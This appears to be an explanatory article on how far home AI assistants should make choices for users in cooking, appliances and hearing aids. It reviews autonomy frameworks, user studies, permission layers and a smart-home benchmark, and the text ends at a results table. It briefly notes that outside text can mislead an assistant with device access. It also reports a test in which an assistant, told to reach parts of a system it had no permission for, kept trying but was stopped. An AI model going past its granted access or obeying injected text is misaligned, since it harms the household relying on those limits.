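# AI assistants that run a user's daily life: how far delegation should extend in cooking, appliances and hearing aids

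## What it means to hand daily tasks to an assistant

AI assistants for the home are programs that take requests in ordinary language and carry them out by sending commands to household devices or using other services for the user. The newest ones run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. They switch lights, order takeaways and plan a week's meals. Hearing aids contain related software, which classifies the sound around the wearer and adjusts the amplification to suit it. All of these products do work that people once did by hand, and some also make choices that people once made for themselves. A wrong choice about a stove or a hearing aid can injure someone.

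Suppose a woman who wears hearing aids is on the bus at twenty to six. She tells the assistant on her phone to get dinner going because her brother is coming at seven. The assistant checks a list of what's in the fridge, picks roast chicken over a vegetable curry, and turns the oven on to 200 °C so that it will be hot when she gets home. At six the heating goes from 17 to 20 °C, on a schedule she set in October. By half past seven the chicken is in the oven, the extractor fan is running, and she and her brother are talking across the table. Her hearing aids have switched from their everyday program (a stored group of settings) to one for speech in noise, which turns down sound from behind her, where the oven timer is.

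The heating did what she had told it to do. She had picked the temperature and the hour, and the thermostat carried them out. Dinner went differently, since all she had settled was that there should be some, at about seven. The dish and the oven temperature came from the assistant, and so did the idea of heating an oven for forty minutes in an empty flat. As for the hearing aids, nobody asked them for anything that evening. Their software treated her brother's voice as the thing to hear and the rest of the kitchen as noise. (To say that software "decides" something is shorthand. It means that the software settled a point which the person had left open.)

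### Automation and delegation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, gives the usual definition of automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human used to perform. That definition covers both the thermostat and the assistant that picked the chicken, so two narrower terms help to distinguish them.

*Task automation* means that a machine carries out a step whose goal and limits the user has set. *Delegation* means handing an assistant a task together with some of the choices it involves. "Heat the oven to 200 degrees at half past six" is task automation, while "Get dinner going" is delegation. The two requests take about the same effort to say, so the difference can be easy to miss. A rough test is whether the user could have said beforehand what the machine would do, as with the oven temperature but not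 the choice of dish.

Delegation is harmless in itself. Anyone who tells a waiter to bring whatever is good has delegated a choice, and much of the appeal of a capable assistant is not having to specify everything. But people can also delegate without meaning to. Amazon (2026) advertises that its new assistant, Alexa+, will adjust the temperature when someone in the room says they are cold, without being explicitly asked. Often the speaker will have wanted that, but they might otherwise have put on a jumper or shut a window, or might only have been making conversation. The assistant picks one interpretation and one remedy, and the speaker may never notice that there were others.

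### Four stages of one task

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, there is an older and finer way to divide a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. At each stage the automation can lie anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and one system can sit at a different point on each. Applied to the evening above, the model gives this:

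| Stage | Dinner | Heating | Hearing aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The assistant reads the fridge list; she supplies the guest and the hour | The thermostat measures the room | Microphones pick up the fan and the voices |
| Analysing it | The assistant works out which dishes fit the ingredients and the time | The thermostat compares 17 degrees with 20 | A classifier labels the sound as speech in noise |
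| Choosing | The assistant picks the chicken and the oven temperature | She picked the temperature and the hour, weeks ago | The software picks the program |
| Acting | The assistant heats the oven; she seasons the chicken and puts it in | The boiler fires | The aids turn down sound from behind her |

The amount of work a machine does is a poor guide to how much control it has. The heating column is almost wholly automatic but involves no real delegation, because she still handles the one stage that involves a preference. In the dinner column, she does much of the physical work but makes almost none of the choices. A cook following a recipe app's instructions on what to make and when to stir is a more extreme example, because the cook does all the physical work.

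The line between analysing and choosing is not clear, though, because an assistant can make much of a choice while formally leaving it to the user. Suppose the assistant had offered her three dinners and waited for an answer. It would already have cut perhaps forty possible dinners down to three and put one of them at the top, and a tired person on a bus takes the top one.

Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes what people do rather than just reducing it. The woman who no longer plans dinner now has to check a plan she did not make. They therefore wanted designers to judge automation chiefly by its effect on human performance, with the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes as further criteria. Their model grew out of work with professionals such as air traffic controllers, who train to supervise machines. Hardly anyone gets such training for home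 appliances, so if anything the point applies more strongly at home.

### Five roles for the user

The four stages describe the task, but a newer scheme focuses on the user's role. It covers AI agents, meaning software that takes actions as well as producing text. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers meant it to operate without the user's involvement. The essay sorts agents into five levels by the role each leaves to the user. Its running example is a research report; the examples below apply its definitions to the kitchen.

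At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*. She plans and cooks the meal, and the assistant helps when she asks. For example, she might ask how much stock 300 grams of rice needs, or tell it to set a timer. The assistant may suggest turning the hob down, but it does not adjust the hob until she agrees. The essay recommends this level for people who are learning a skill and for work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

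A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the user. The assistant drafts a menu for Sunday, the user strikes out the fish, and the assistant then writes the shopping list and watches the oven while she makes the sauce. She can edit anything it produces and take over its part at any time. Google sells something similar for household routines. According to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*, a subscriber describes an automation in words, the app drafts it, and the subscriber adjusts and saves the draft. The delegation ends when the user saves, and the routine then runs as task automation within limits she has read.

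When the user is a *consultant*, the assistant takes the lead. For example, it plans a week of dinners, asks whether the user's brother still avoids dairy, and revises the plan when she complains about all the pasta. She can pause the assistant and ask for changes, but she may not be able to edit the plan directly or take over a step.

An *approver* hears from the assistant only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. For example, the assistant chooses a recipe and fills the basket, then asks for approval before it pays. An assistant that consults would ask the user what she wants to eat, whereas this one asks whether chicken is all right. Google has such a product too. *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that the Gemini assistant can work food-ordering apps inside a virtual phone, with the user confirming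 the order. As the essay points out, the weakness of this role is that people who have stopped paying attention approve things without reading them.

The last role is the *observer*, who can read a log of what the assistant did and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control. The assistant shops, schedules and heats the oven, and she finds out about dinner only once it is cooking. The essay concedes that the risks at this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, though it allows for tasks so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse. Few household tasks are like that. The off-switch is also a poor safeguard in a kitchen, because shutting everything down partway through cooking can leave a half-cooked chicken in a cooling oven, which is itself a hazard.

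The essay's central claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Designers can give a very capable agent little autonomy by making it consult the user before each step, or let a limited one run unsupervised on a simple, well-bounded job. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from the range of tools an agent can use. A mechanical thermostat, for example, can do only one thing, but it runs all winter without needing anyone's approval.

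How much an assistant does without asking seems to be a design choice, separate from how capable it is. A manufacturer can ship a better model that still asks before heating the oven, though people often assume that assistants will naturally ask less as they improve. Capability does affect how much delegation is wise, since an assistant that often misjudges cooking times should not choose them alone. But a person may want to choose her own dinner even if the assistant would choose well.

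The essay presents an argument rather than an experiment, and the one measurement it proposes fits poorly with its thesis. Testers would run an agent without help, then add user involvement step by step until the agent passed some threshold of success. The amount of help it needed would determine its autonomy level. An agent that stops to ask would correctly get a low level, but so would one that never asks and keeps burning the rice. The test would mix up what the designers intended with what the agent can do, which the essay otherwise treats as separate.

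Giving an assistant one level is also difficult because the user's role depends more on the choice being made than on the product. During a single evening, the same woman was an operator for the seasoning, something like an approver for her groceries, and an observer for her hearing aids.

### What is on sale in late 2026

Products that do much of this are already in people's homes. Amazon's Alexa+, which Amazon says learns a household's routines and its members' tastes, is fully available in the United States and Canada and in early access in eleven other countries, most recently Japan, on 29 October. In the United States it is included in a Prime membership and costs everyone else $19.99 a month, though a limited text chat is free (Amazon, 2026). Google's counterpart, Gemini for Home, was still labelled early access in mid-October, according to release notes reprinted in Droid Life's *Google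 Home Gets 14+ Improvements in Fresh Update* (2026). Google listed its voice assistant in 20 countries in August, and in November it announced an expansion to six more, including India and Brazil. Owners of Google's speakers and displays can keep the older Google Assistant until 2 August 2027, when Gemini will replace it completely, according to *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* (Schenck, 2026). Google also lets outside assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT connect to its home platform through Home MCP. Samsung's SmartThings links the company's appliances, which can adjust themselves to the food in the fridge or the owner's sleep, according to *How smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world* (Shivam, September 2026). The same article reports that Apple's Siri takes actions across the apps on an iPhone, and that Apple's Home app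 is gaining functions that describe what a security camera recorded.

An assistant can affect people other than the "user" who agreed to it. Under Google's terms, when one member of a household opts in, Google makes Gemini for Home available on every eligible device there, including devices added later, and everyone in the home can use it. A brother could eat a meal chosen by an assistant that only his sister agreed to.

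### A testable question

Nobody can run an experiment on whether assistants should "run the home". Researchers can gather evidence once a proposal specifies which choice the assistant would make, what would happen if it chose badly and to whom, and how the person would undo the effects.

There is little reason to make an assistant ask before setting the living-room temperature, because if 20 degrees is too warm, someone can turn a dial. Choosing a dish is harder to delegate. A dull dinner spoils an evening, but the wrong ingredient could put an allergic guest in hospital, so the assistant is deciding about safety as well as taste. Heating an oven in an empty flat is usually harmless but can occasionally cause harm, and the woman on the bus can switch it off only if she knows something is wrong and her phone has a signal.

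Hearing aids raise a problem that cooking and appliances mostly do not. If an assistant changes the program on a user's hearing aids, she can change it back with a tap. But the change may last for hours, because she may not realize that she is missing sounds.

A user's attempt to take back control can also fail. In October, Droid Life listed repairs to Gemini for Home, including one for the word "stop". The assistant could take it as the end of the conversation and leave the timer, alarm or music running. The bug was small and presumably mostly annoyed people, but it suggests that testers should measure whether people can stop a device in practice, rather than rely on a list of features.

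Once those three things are fixed, a claim about delegation can be tested. One such claim is that an assistant may choose the dish and the cooking time if it asks before heating anything. A trial could compare households that cook this way with households that cook unaided, and count burnt food, ovens left on, allergens served, minutes saved and choices that people later wished they had made themselves. The unaided group is essential because people also forget ovens, and if an assistant errs less often than a tired cook, there is a good case for letting it do more. The trial would also have to include some requests that no sensible person should approve, such as heating the oven when nobody will be home until midnight, and record how many people approve them.

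## How much control people want to keep, and over which tasks

It helps to know which choices people would mind losing before comparing households that cook with an assistant to those that cook without one. Some of the most direct evidence comes from research on household robots. A robot that prepares a snack is more complex than an assistant that heats an oven, but its owner faces the same question of which decisions to keep and which to leave to the machine.

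### Four robots and the feeling of control

In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine owning such a robot, to measure their *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling one's actions and what follows from them. Everyone watched a 90-second video of the same robot doing chores, then read descriptions of four versions of it. The first was fully autonomous. It obeyed general commands and could start a chore unasked if it detected a need. The second learned chores from the user's demonstrations. A hired professional steered the third remotely, and the user steered the fourth by remote control. After each description, participants answered six questions on a five-point scale, including how much control they would have and how responsible they would feel for the outcome. The average of the six answers was that version's score.

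The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the scores. The model predicts a score of 3.365 for the robot that the user steers. It subtracts 0.865 if a robot acts autonomously and 1.996 if a third party is involved, whether that is the manufacturer who wrote the program or the professional at the controls. When both are true, an interaction term adds back 0.980.

| Robot | Sum | Predicted score |
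|---|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.365 | 3.4 |
| The user taught it, and it acts alone | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programmed it, and it acts alone | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.5 |
| A professional steers it | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.4 |

The two lowest-rated robots are about a tenth of a point apart, which is not a significant difference. Their ratings are close because letting the robot act alone lowers the rating only when the user is in charge, by 0.865 points. When someone else is in charge, the interaction term offsets that drop (−0.865 + 0.980 is slightly above zero), presumably because the user has little control left to lose. People who neither wrote the program nor hold the controller seem to feel about equally shut out whether a computer or a stranger moves the arm.

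The robot that the user had taught also acted alone, yet it scored one point higher than the manufacturer's. Yang and colleagues explain that the user had decided beforehand what it would do. That makes it close to task automation, like a preset heating schedule. One participant liked being able to "teach it and test it". But the description of the taught robot also included a controller for taking over if the user was unhappy with it, whereas the manufacturer's robot had only an off-switch and might start chores on its own initiative. Some of the difference in scores could be due to the controller, and the survey cannot separate its effect from that of the teaching.

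Trust also made a large difference. Participants who said they trusted the third party gave scores about 1.25 points higher, which would raise the professionally steered robot's score to 2.6, the same as the taught robot's.

### From houseplants to a child's snack

In the second half of the survey, participants ranked the four robots for six household tasks, after the researchers dropped two others that confused people. Participants preferred the two autonomous robots for watering plants and fetching the mail. Over 90% of those who called these tasks low-risk ranked one of the two first. At least a third of participants raised worries about trust or security, such as a stranger reading the address on a parcel.

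People ranked the options differently for feeding the dog and playing board games with an ill mother. Most often they wanted to steer the robot themselves, but they split over the second choice. Some preferred the professional, saying it would be like hiring a pet sitter, while 43% ranked the taught robot above the professional, including everyone who said they distrusted third parties.

The last two tasks involved health. In one, the robot helped make an after-school snack for a young child with allergies. In the other, it fetched prescribed medicine for the user, who was recovering from surgery. Participants overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves, and the fully autonomous robot came last in both tasks. Even a robot they had taught was no longer good enough. Half the participants explained their rankings by the risk and their wish for more control, and one wrote, "I only trust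 myself here." The taught robot's appeal was that its owner had settled everything in advance. That may not be possible with allergies, because someone may buy a new brand of biscuits after the demonstration.

People's wish to control the robot doesn't show that their control makes the snack safer. A parent steering a robot arm over a video link can also misread a label, and some participants rated the user-steered robot lower because they doubted they could operate it.

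The sample was also small and narrow. Yang and colleagues recruited a convenience sample of 21 people at one American university. Eighteen were women, all were aged 18 to 34, and few had used robots before. The participants judged machines they had never used, in situations many of them had probably never faced. It is believable that people want more involvement as the risk rises, but the coefficients are much too uncertain to apply to other people or machines.

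### Being asked, and forgiving mistakes

Those imagined robots never made mistakes. In *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants*, Chiang, Chou and colleagues (2020) staged mistakes deliberately. Twenty people in Taiwan, aged 20 to 33, came to a laboratory furnished as a living room and imagined that it could predict which appliance they wanted. Each acted out twelve scenes, such as waking up and wanting the light. A researcher secretly controlled the appliances (the Wizard of Oz method), turning them on early or late, or turning on a different one from the one the participant had in mind. Participants also received messages giving the system's confidence, such as "I have 20% confidence that you want to turn on the AC".

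Participants did not see every wrong action as a failure. One man who wanted the air conditioning got the television instead and decided that the system was predicting what he would do next. Another participant excused a mix-up because the two remote controls were side by side. Wrong guesses seemed understandable to participants when the system's confidence was low, but they were harsher about errors made with high confidence. Most were happy for the system to act without asking when its confidence was high, and wanted it to ask first when its confidence was low. Hardly anyone liked an appliance turning on without a message.

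The consequences of a mistake also mattered. One participant, who was already walking towards the switch, did not mind turning off the wrong appliance, but another resented having to cross the room to do so. One said that a system should ask before turning on gas or anything dangerous. Another wanted it to ask about the television whenever children were in the room, in case they stopped reading.

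Participants also suggested ways to improve the system's guesses, some of which meant changing their own behaviour. One participant would move the remote controls further apart, and had started staring at the light switch in the hope of raising the system's confidence.

This tolerance probably does not extend to the kitchen. The four appliances were a television, an air conditioner, a lamp and a fan, and a mistake with any of them meant only a few extra steps for the participant. A reasonable mistake can also be unsafe. If an assistant heats the oven at six because the user usually cooks then, its guess is sensible, but on an evening when she is away it leaves a hot oven in an empty flat.

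In a 2024 Wizard of Oz experiment on voice assistants, all six users wanted to be asked before the assistant operated a device, even when the answer seemed obvious. Six design students in a control room played the assistant for the users, who each spent about two and a half hours in a studio flat and believed they were talking to software. The students always asked before operating a device. They spoke up unprompted 180 times, or about 30 times per user, and nobody reported being annoyed. One man who was playing the guitar over background music welcomed the offer to turn the music down, but he would not have wanted it to happen without his agreement. A woman who had just put on a film felt the same about switching off her music, since on rare occasions she might want both.

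The same users turned down many suggestions they liked. A woman who refused an offer to switch off the television said afterwards she hoped to get it again. An assistant that treats every refusal as dislike would therefore stop making some useful suggestions.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. The students had instructions to respect users' agency and never acted without being asked, so their users could only guess how unrequested actions would feel. Chiang and colleagues' participants experienced such actions and mostly accepted them, at least when the system was confident. Thirty interruptions may be pleasant on the first afternoon but tiresome by the third month, and neither experiment lasted long enough to test this.

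### Living with a thermostat that learns

The Nest thermostat provides evidence from longer use. It went on sale in October 2011 and was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It built a weekly schedule from the adjustments people made, and when its motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours, it stopped heating or cooling the house to the usual level. Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had installed a Nest, and ten households kept diaries for three weeks.

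Most participants liked the learning thermostat, mainly because it was much easier to use than their old one. Nine thought it had remembered their settings well enough, and eight thought the learning worked badly. One man was content with it in February, but by August he was considering removing it. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so he had turned the temperature down for her, and the thermostat had learned the lower setting as his new routine. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. Another participant called the device "arrogant" because it would not leave the temperature alone for a single evening.

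These owners could still turn the dial whenever they were too warm, but each turn now also affected the schedule for the coming weeks in a way they could neither see nor predict. One man erased the whole schedule and then limited himself to three adjustments a day. Another was working at home when the house warmed to about 80 °F (27 °C) because the thermostat had classed it as empty. He turned the feature off, but still walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours to be safe. A week later he found that the air conditioning had been running all day with nobody home.

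An action can be easy to reverse even when its effect on the system's later behaviour is not. The 2012 Nest thermostat had no convenient way to mark a change as an exception. An assistant that understands language might do better, because its owner could say that a lower temperature is only for the weekend.

Yang and Newman's participants were mostly well-off, technically skilled people who had chosen to buy a $249 thermostat. They may have been more forgiving than most people, and they tinkered more. Several were reluctant to give up the learning features even after complaining about them, which is some evidence that people want to delegate control but object to how badly the features worked.

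Improving manual control is an alternative to automating heating, but in one small study it brought only a modest gain and left much for automation to improve. Koehler, Ziebart and colleagues (2013) gave ten people feedback on their energy use and a way to operate their thermostats remotely for three months. Participants appreciated these tools and controlled their heating with 78.8% accuracy, a 6.3% improvement on managing without them.

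### When the alternative is another person

Almost everyone in these studies could have got up and pressed a switch. The strongest argument for delegating more applies to people who cannot, because their alternative to a machine is often another person. Someone who depends on a carer to eat has already lost control over the pace of the meal and the chance to eat alone. A machine that takes over the carer's part can give some of that back, even if it does nearly all the physical work.

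In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested a robot arm that feeds people with a fork. Ten people with mobility impairments, most of them paralysed by spinal injuries, used it in the laboratory to eat pieces of fruit. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose the fruit, whether the robot speared it straight down or at a tilt, the angle at which the fork would reach the mouth, and when it should approach. Three other versions each automated one of these steps, either the spearing, the timing or the final transfer. The researchers also staged errors in some trials and had eight more people with impairments judge videos of the robot.

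Participants showed no statistically significant preference between the versions. With only ten people in the study, that is weak evidence that they were indifferent. The comparison was also narrower than the title suggests, because one robot left users every step and the others left them every step but one. Automating a single step did little to reduce the effort, so users had little reason to prefer one version over another. In an earlier session, the same participants had used a fully autonomous version, in which they named a fruit and the robot did the rest. They agreed that the low-autonomy version took more effort than the fully autonomous one.

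People with more severe limitations gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy. One participant, who already had a robot arm with no autonomous features, said it took him around 45 minutes to steer it manually to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth. The laboratory trials averaged a minute and a half. Another participant wanted to give one command and then control only the speed, leaving the rest to the robot. A third liked the idea of eating quietly alone.

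These people were willing to let the robot control how the fork moves, and they hoped to gain a say in when they eat and with whom. On average, they would accept the robot failing to pick up the food about 30% of the time and failing to bring it to the mouth about 25% of the time. Those figures are a poor guide to what people would accept in daily life, because they come from trials in which an operator sat beside an emergency stop and the robot recovered from each error on the next try.

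*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025) reports on a feeding robot used outside the laboratory. Six people used it to eat meals of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room, and one man fed himself ten meals with it over five days at home. When problems arose, users got past them by changing how much the robot did on its own. One of the participants in 2020 had suggested a similar arrangement, in which the robot would act alone until it failed at something and then ask him how to proceed.

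For such users, insisting on approving every step can take away independence. The same is true for an older person with stiff hands who would otherwise wait for a neighbour to set the oven. But delegating a task to a machine does not always end the dependence on other people. One participant said the robot would be most useful if he could set it up alone or with very little help. If somebody else has to mount the arm and configure the software each morning, he still needs that person, but at a different time of day.

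### Does keeping control keep people well?

Some also claim that control is good for people's health, whether or not they like having it. If so, an assistant that took over enough choices might harm even a user who was glad to be rid of them. The best-known support for this claim is an experiment by two psychologists, reported in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that nursing-home residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing left to decide.

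The experiment, often called the plant study because it also involved houseplants, sampled 45 residents of a nursing home in Connecticut. According to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the home's administrator called a meeting on each of two floors. She told fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves, and second-floor residents that the staff were responsible for them. Rodin and Langer reported that eighteen months later the fourth-floor residents were still doing better on nurses' ratings and health, and that fewer of them had died.

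They then had to correct the finding on deaths. The Skeptic's *Hotels and houseplants* reports that the correction reduced the z-score from 3.14 to 1.73. A z-score measures how far a result lies from the result expected from chance alone. On the usual two-sided test, chance would produce a difference as large as the first figure about once in 600 experiments, and as large as the second about once in 12. The conventional threshold for statistical significance is once in 20. McKnight's, in *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, quotes the correction, in which the researchers called the outcome "only marginally significant" and asked for a more cautious reading.

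The mortality result misses the significance threshold, but with a sample of this size that leaves open whether there was a true effect, so the Skeptic goes too far in concluding that there was none. The allocation by floor is a more serious weakness, and the correction does not address it. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to the two treatments, so any other difference between the floors, such as one especially kind nurse, could look like an effect of responsibility. This problem affects the nurses' ratings as much as the deaths.

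Yang and colleagues cite newer research that links a stronger sense of control with better health in older adults, but the causation could run in either direction, since healthy people have more control over their days. Even if Langer and Rodin were right, they gave a few choices to people who had hardly any, so it would not follow that a busy adult suffers when software picks her dinner. The experiment is more relevant to an older person whose family and carers already make most of her decisions, and for whom an assistant might take over the rest.

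### Whose choices?

In many homes, one person sets up an assistant that others also live with. This can lead to what researchers call *robot-mediated paternalism*, in which a robot acts for a person's supposed benefit but the person does not know or share the aim. A relative may well have set that aim.

In the board-game task in the survey by Yang and colleagues, the "user" is a grown-up child who is out of town, but the ill mother is the one who plays against the robot. Participants said which robot they would choose for her, and one wanted the robot that "best represents me". Nobody answered from the mother's point of view. To her, a robot that her daughter taught is still a robot that someone else programmed. Going by the survey's figures, she might feel nearer to 1.5 than to 2.5 unless she trusted her daughter's judgment, but the survey did not test that case.

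Yang and Newman found disputes over thermostat control in the households they studied. One man wrote his thermostat's schedule by hand so that the device would not learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature needlessly high or low and forgot to adjust it when they left. His schedule may have saved money, but it also meant that the man, who had bought the thermostat, had decided the rest of his family would no longer influence the routine temperature. The main user was a man in 18 of the 19 households.

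The same technology can also help the person who has less say. One woman found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than touch it. After her household got a Nest, she changed the temperature from her phone.

Carers often have good reasons to set limits. A parent should decide which ingredients an assistant may never put in a six-year-old's lunch. If a man with dementia has twice left the gas on, a limit his daughter sets on the cooker may allow him to keep living at home. The same limit on a father who is merely slow and a bit forgetful overrules a competent adult in his own kitchen. The software receives both limits as a rule from the account holder, so the account holder alone should not decide which case applies. Between partners, competence may not be in question, and one may control the settings only because they set up the app first.

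Researchers have mostly heard from the person who uses the app. Yang and Newman interviewed only the main user in 15 of their 19 households. The man who kept his family out of the schedule lived with another adult and two children, and there is no record of what they thought of the temperature.

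## How a spoken request becomes a device command

One use Amazon envisions for Alexa+ is choosing a wash cycle when, for example, a parent says that a child's football jersey needs a deep clean but only cold water. Amazon has released a toolkit that lets manufacturers connect all of an appliance's functions to Alexa+, so owners don't have to look for them in an app. Digital Trends gives the example of a washer with 30 cycles. It reports that the toolkit supports Bosch, Whirlpool and four other brands, and that Amazon still labels it a preview.

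Washing the jersey is a good task to delegate, because few people know what 30 cycles do, and people already ruin clothes when they choose the settings themselves. But the parent has given only one goal and one limit, and the machine needs a cycle, a temperature, a spin speed and a start time, so the assistant has to get the missing settings from somewhere else.

### From the jersey to the wash cycle

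In *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe every step from request to command in IoTGPT, a research assistant they built on Samsung's SmartThings platform. Amazon's software may work differently, but any assistant has to carry out roughly the same steps.

Speech recognition first turns the sound into text. Even a small error at this step can change the meaning of the request. If the software drops "only" from "cold water only", the text expresses a preference for cold water instead of a limit.

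A language model then classifies the request. IoTGPT sorts requests into commands to carry out now, rules that wait for a trigger, and questions about the state of the home. The jersey sentence looks like a command, and the first guess is to start the wash. But the parent never said to start the machine, and she may still be holding the jersey and want to know which cycle to use.

Before the model proposes any action, IoTGPT fetches a list of the connected devices and their functions from the platform. Without the list, a model asked to get a bedroom ready for sleep may propose lowering blinds that the room doesn't have. For the jersey, the list shows whether there is a washer and which cycles and temperatures it offers. The assistant also needs the washer's current state, because it may be in the middle of another load. Neither the list nor the washer's state shows what is in the drum, so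 only the parent knows if a wool jumper is in there with the jersey.

IoTGPT next breaks the request into smaller tasks and writes device commands for each, leaving a blank wherever the user has not given a value. For the washer, the result might look like this:

| Setting | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Cold | The parent said so |
| Cycle | Heavy soil | The model's reading of "deep clean" |
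| Spin speed | 800 turns a minute | How the family usually washes sports kit |
| Start | Now | The model's guess |

IoTGPT fills in details missing from a request using a table of the user's preferences, which it builds from earlier choices and corrections. It records preferences by their effect on the room, so if someone's idea of "cool" has been 22 °C on the air conditioner, it can aim for something similar with a fan in a room that has no air conditioner. When it has no evidence about a preference, it uses a cautious default and marks the choice for the user to check.

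A request can conflict with a remembered preference, as when a parent asks for a jersey to be deep cleaned in cold water but the family normally washes sports kit at 40 °C. The assistant should follow the request, since the fabric limits the temperature. The choice is harder if the heavy-soil cycle has no cold setting, because the assistant must then give up either the deep clean or the cold water. It should keep the water cold or ask the parent, because a dirty jersey can be washed again but shrinkage can't be undone.

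IoTGPT shows the user the full plan once, before running it, and she can change any part. Yu and colleagues chose a single review over a question at every step to save the user effort. The software also stores her corrections, which helps if she always wants a slower spin but not if she wanted it only for this jersey. The Nest owner had the same problem when his thermostat treated his daughter's visit as a new routine.

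Memory also makes the assistant faster. IoTGPT reuses command sequences it has already worked out, and Yu and colleagues report delays up to 78% shorter than those of the systems they compared it with. In their experiments, one earlier system took up to 151 seconds to process a simple instruction. IoTGPT could presumably also reuse a wrong sequence if it gets past the review.

The platform then sends the commands to the washer. A careful assistant reads the washer's state afterward to confirm that it is running the right cycle in cold water. This check would reveal an open door or a lost connection, but it can't reveal a misunderstanding. If the assistant had missed the limit and chosen 40 °C, it would read back 40 °C and report success.

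### What an assistant can reach

A *permission layer* between the assistant and the washer is the software that controls which devices an assistant can see and which commands it can send. It has become more important now that the assistant and the home platform can come from different companies. *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home* (Li, 2026) reports that Google announced Home MCP on 16 September. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, created to connect AI applications to outside data and tools.

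Home MCP is in early access for American subscribers to a $20-a-month plan. According to Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude*, setting it up involves creating a project in Google's cloud service, which will put off most households for now. The owner must also explicitly authorise the assistant. The assistant can then list the rooms and devices, check their state, search a log of past events and control compatible devices, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move*.

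Google sets some limits for everyone, such as blocking third-party assistants from unlocking doors. These limits protect people who would never open a settings page, and they don't depend on the language model working correctly. This independence is useful because text from outside the home, such as a message, can mislead an assistant that has access to devices.

An assistant can still take any action that Google has not blocked. Shivam reports that users do not configure the restrictions device by device, so a family that trusts Claude with the washer but not with the heating would have to rely on Claude not to change the heating. Digital Trends advises readers to grant access "one permission at a time", which is difficult under that design. Blocking an assistant from unlocking doors also does not limit what it can read. Google suggests asking how many loads of laundry the household did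 in a week, and the log used to answer that question could also show when the home is usually empty.

Blocking by type of action also requires the platform to identify each device correctly. A separate Google rule for manufacturers, which predates Home MCP, requires the user to confirm a command on a secured phone or with a PIN before it unlocks a door, turns off a camera or disables a security system. (Once a user has set this up, makers of cloud-connected devices may offer a way to opt out.) The same policies forbid manufacturers to register a device as the wrong type, such as a space heater as a dimmable light. But an owner can create a similar problem without breaking any rule by plugging an old heater into a smart plug, because the platform then identifies only the plug.

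Home Assistant, a free, open-source platform that people usually run on their own hardware, has a different design. According to its official documentation, *Model Context Protocol*, an outside assistant can use two built-in sets of tools. The "Device control" set can read and control only the devices the user has chosen to expose. The other set can read everything, including logs and history, and perform any action. Shivam's description of Home Assistant, in which the user chooses which devices to expose one at a time, therefore fits only the "Device control" set.

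A new setup switches on both sets of tools, along with any that add-ons bring later. The broader set works only for administrators, but the person who connects an assistant to a home is likely to be one. An owner could leave her oven off the list, connect Claude with the default settings and wrongly believe that Claude cannot reach the oven. The list limits Claude's access only if she turns off the option that exposes all tools and selects Device control alone. Setups older than this option keep their previous selection.

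With that change, the list protects against dangers that no platform could anticipate, such as a garage heater that one family knows to be faulty. But it relies on the owner's judgement, and she can add the front door. Listing a device also lets the assistant both read its status and control it. If she exposes the washer so that the assistant can tell her when the load is done, the assistant can start the washer as well. A read-only setting is available, off by default, but it covers every device on the connection.

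Narrow limits make an assistant less useful. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, wanted an assistant that could repair a faulty smart home as well as operate it. They rejected Home Assistant's interface for exposed devices because it left out all administrative work, and wrote their own set of tools with a temporary access token that the owner could revoke. They then told the assistant to fetch information from parts of the system it had no permission to enter. It kept trying with the tools it had, but could not get the information. This was an informal test on a system without any critical devices, but it shows the advantage of a limit outside the model.

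### How often assistants get it wrong

An assistant with the right permissions can still start the wrong machine. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the Chinese appliance maker Midea and several universities, measures such errors in simulated homes. The smallest are flats with five or six devices on average, and the largest has 31 rooms and 135 devices. GPT-5 drafted 1,100 requests, a simulator checked that each made sense in its home, and people reviewed the results. For requests that change something in the home, the testers compared its final state with the intended one.

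They tested 13 models. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by three of the strongest and by Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest. Each model began with little more than a list of rooms and devices and had to look up the rest, as an assistant in a real home would.

| Kind of request | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single command | 94.0 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 69.3 |
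| Several devices or conditions | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.0 | 45.6 |
| Ambiguous request | 92.0 | 91.3 | 84.7 | 72.0 |
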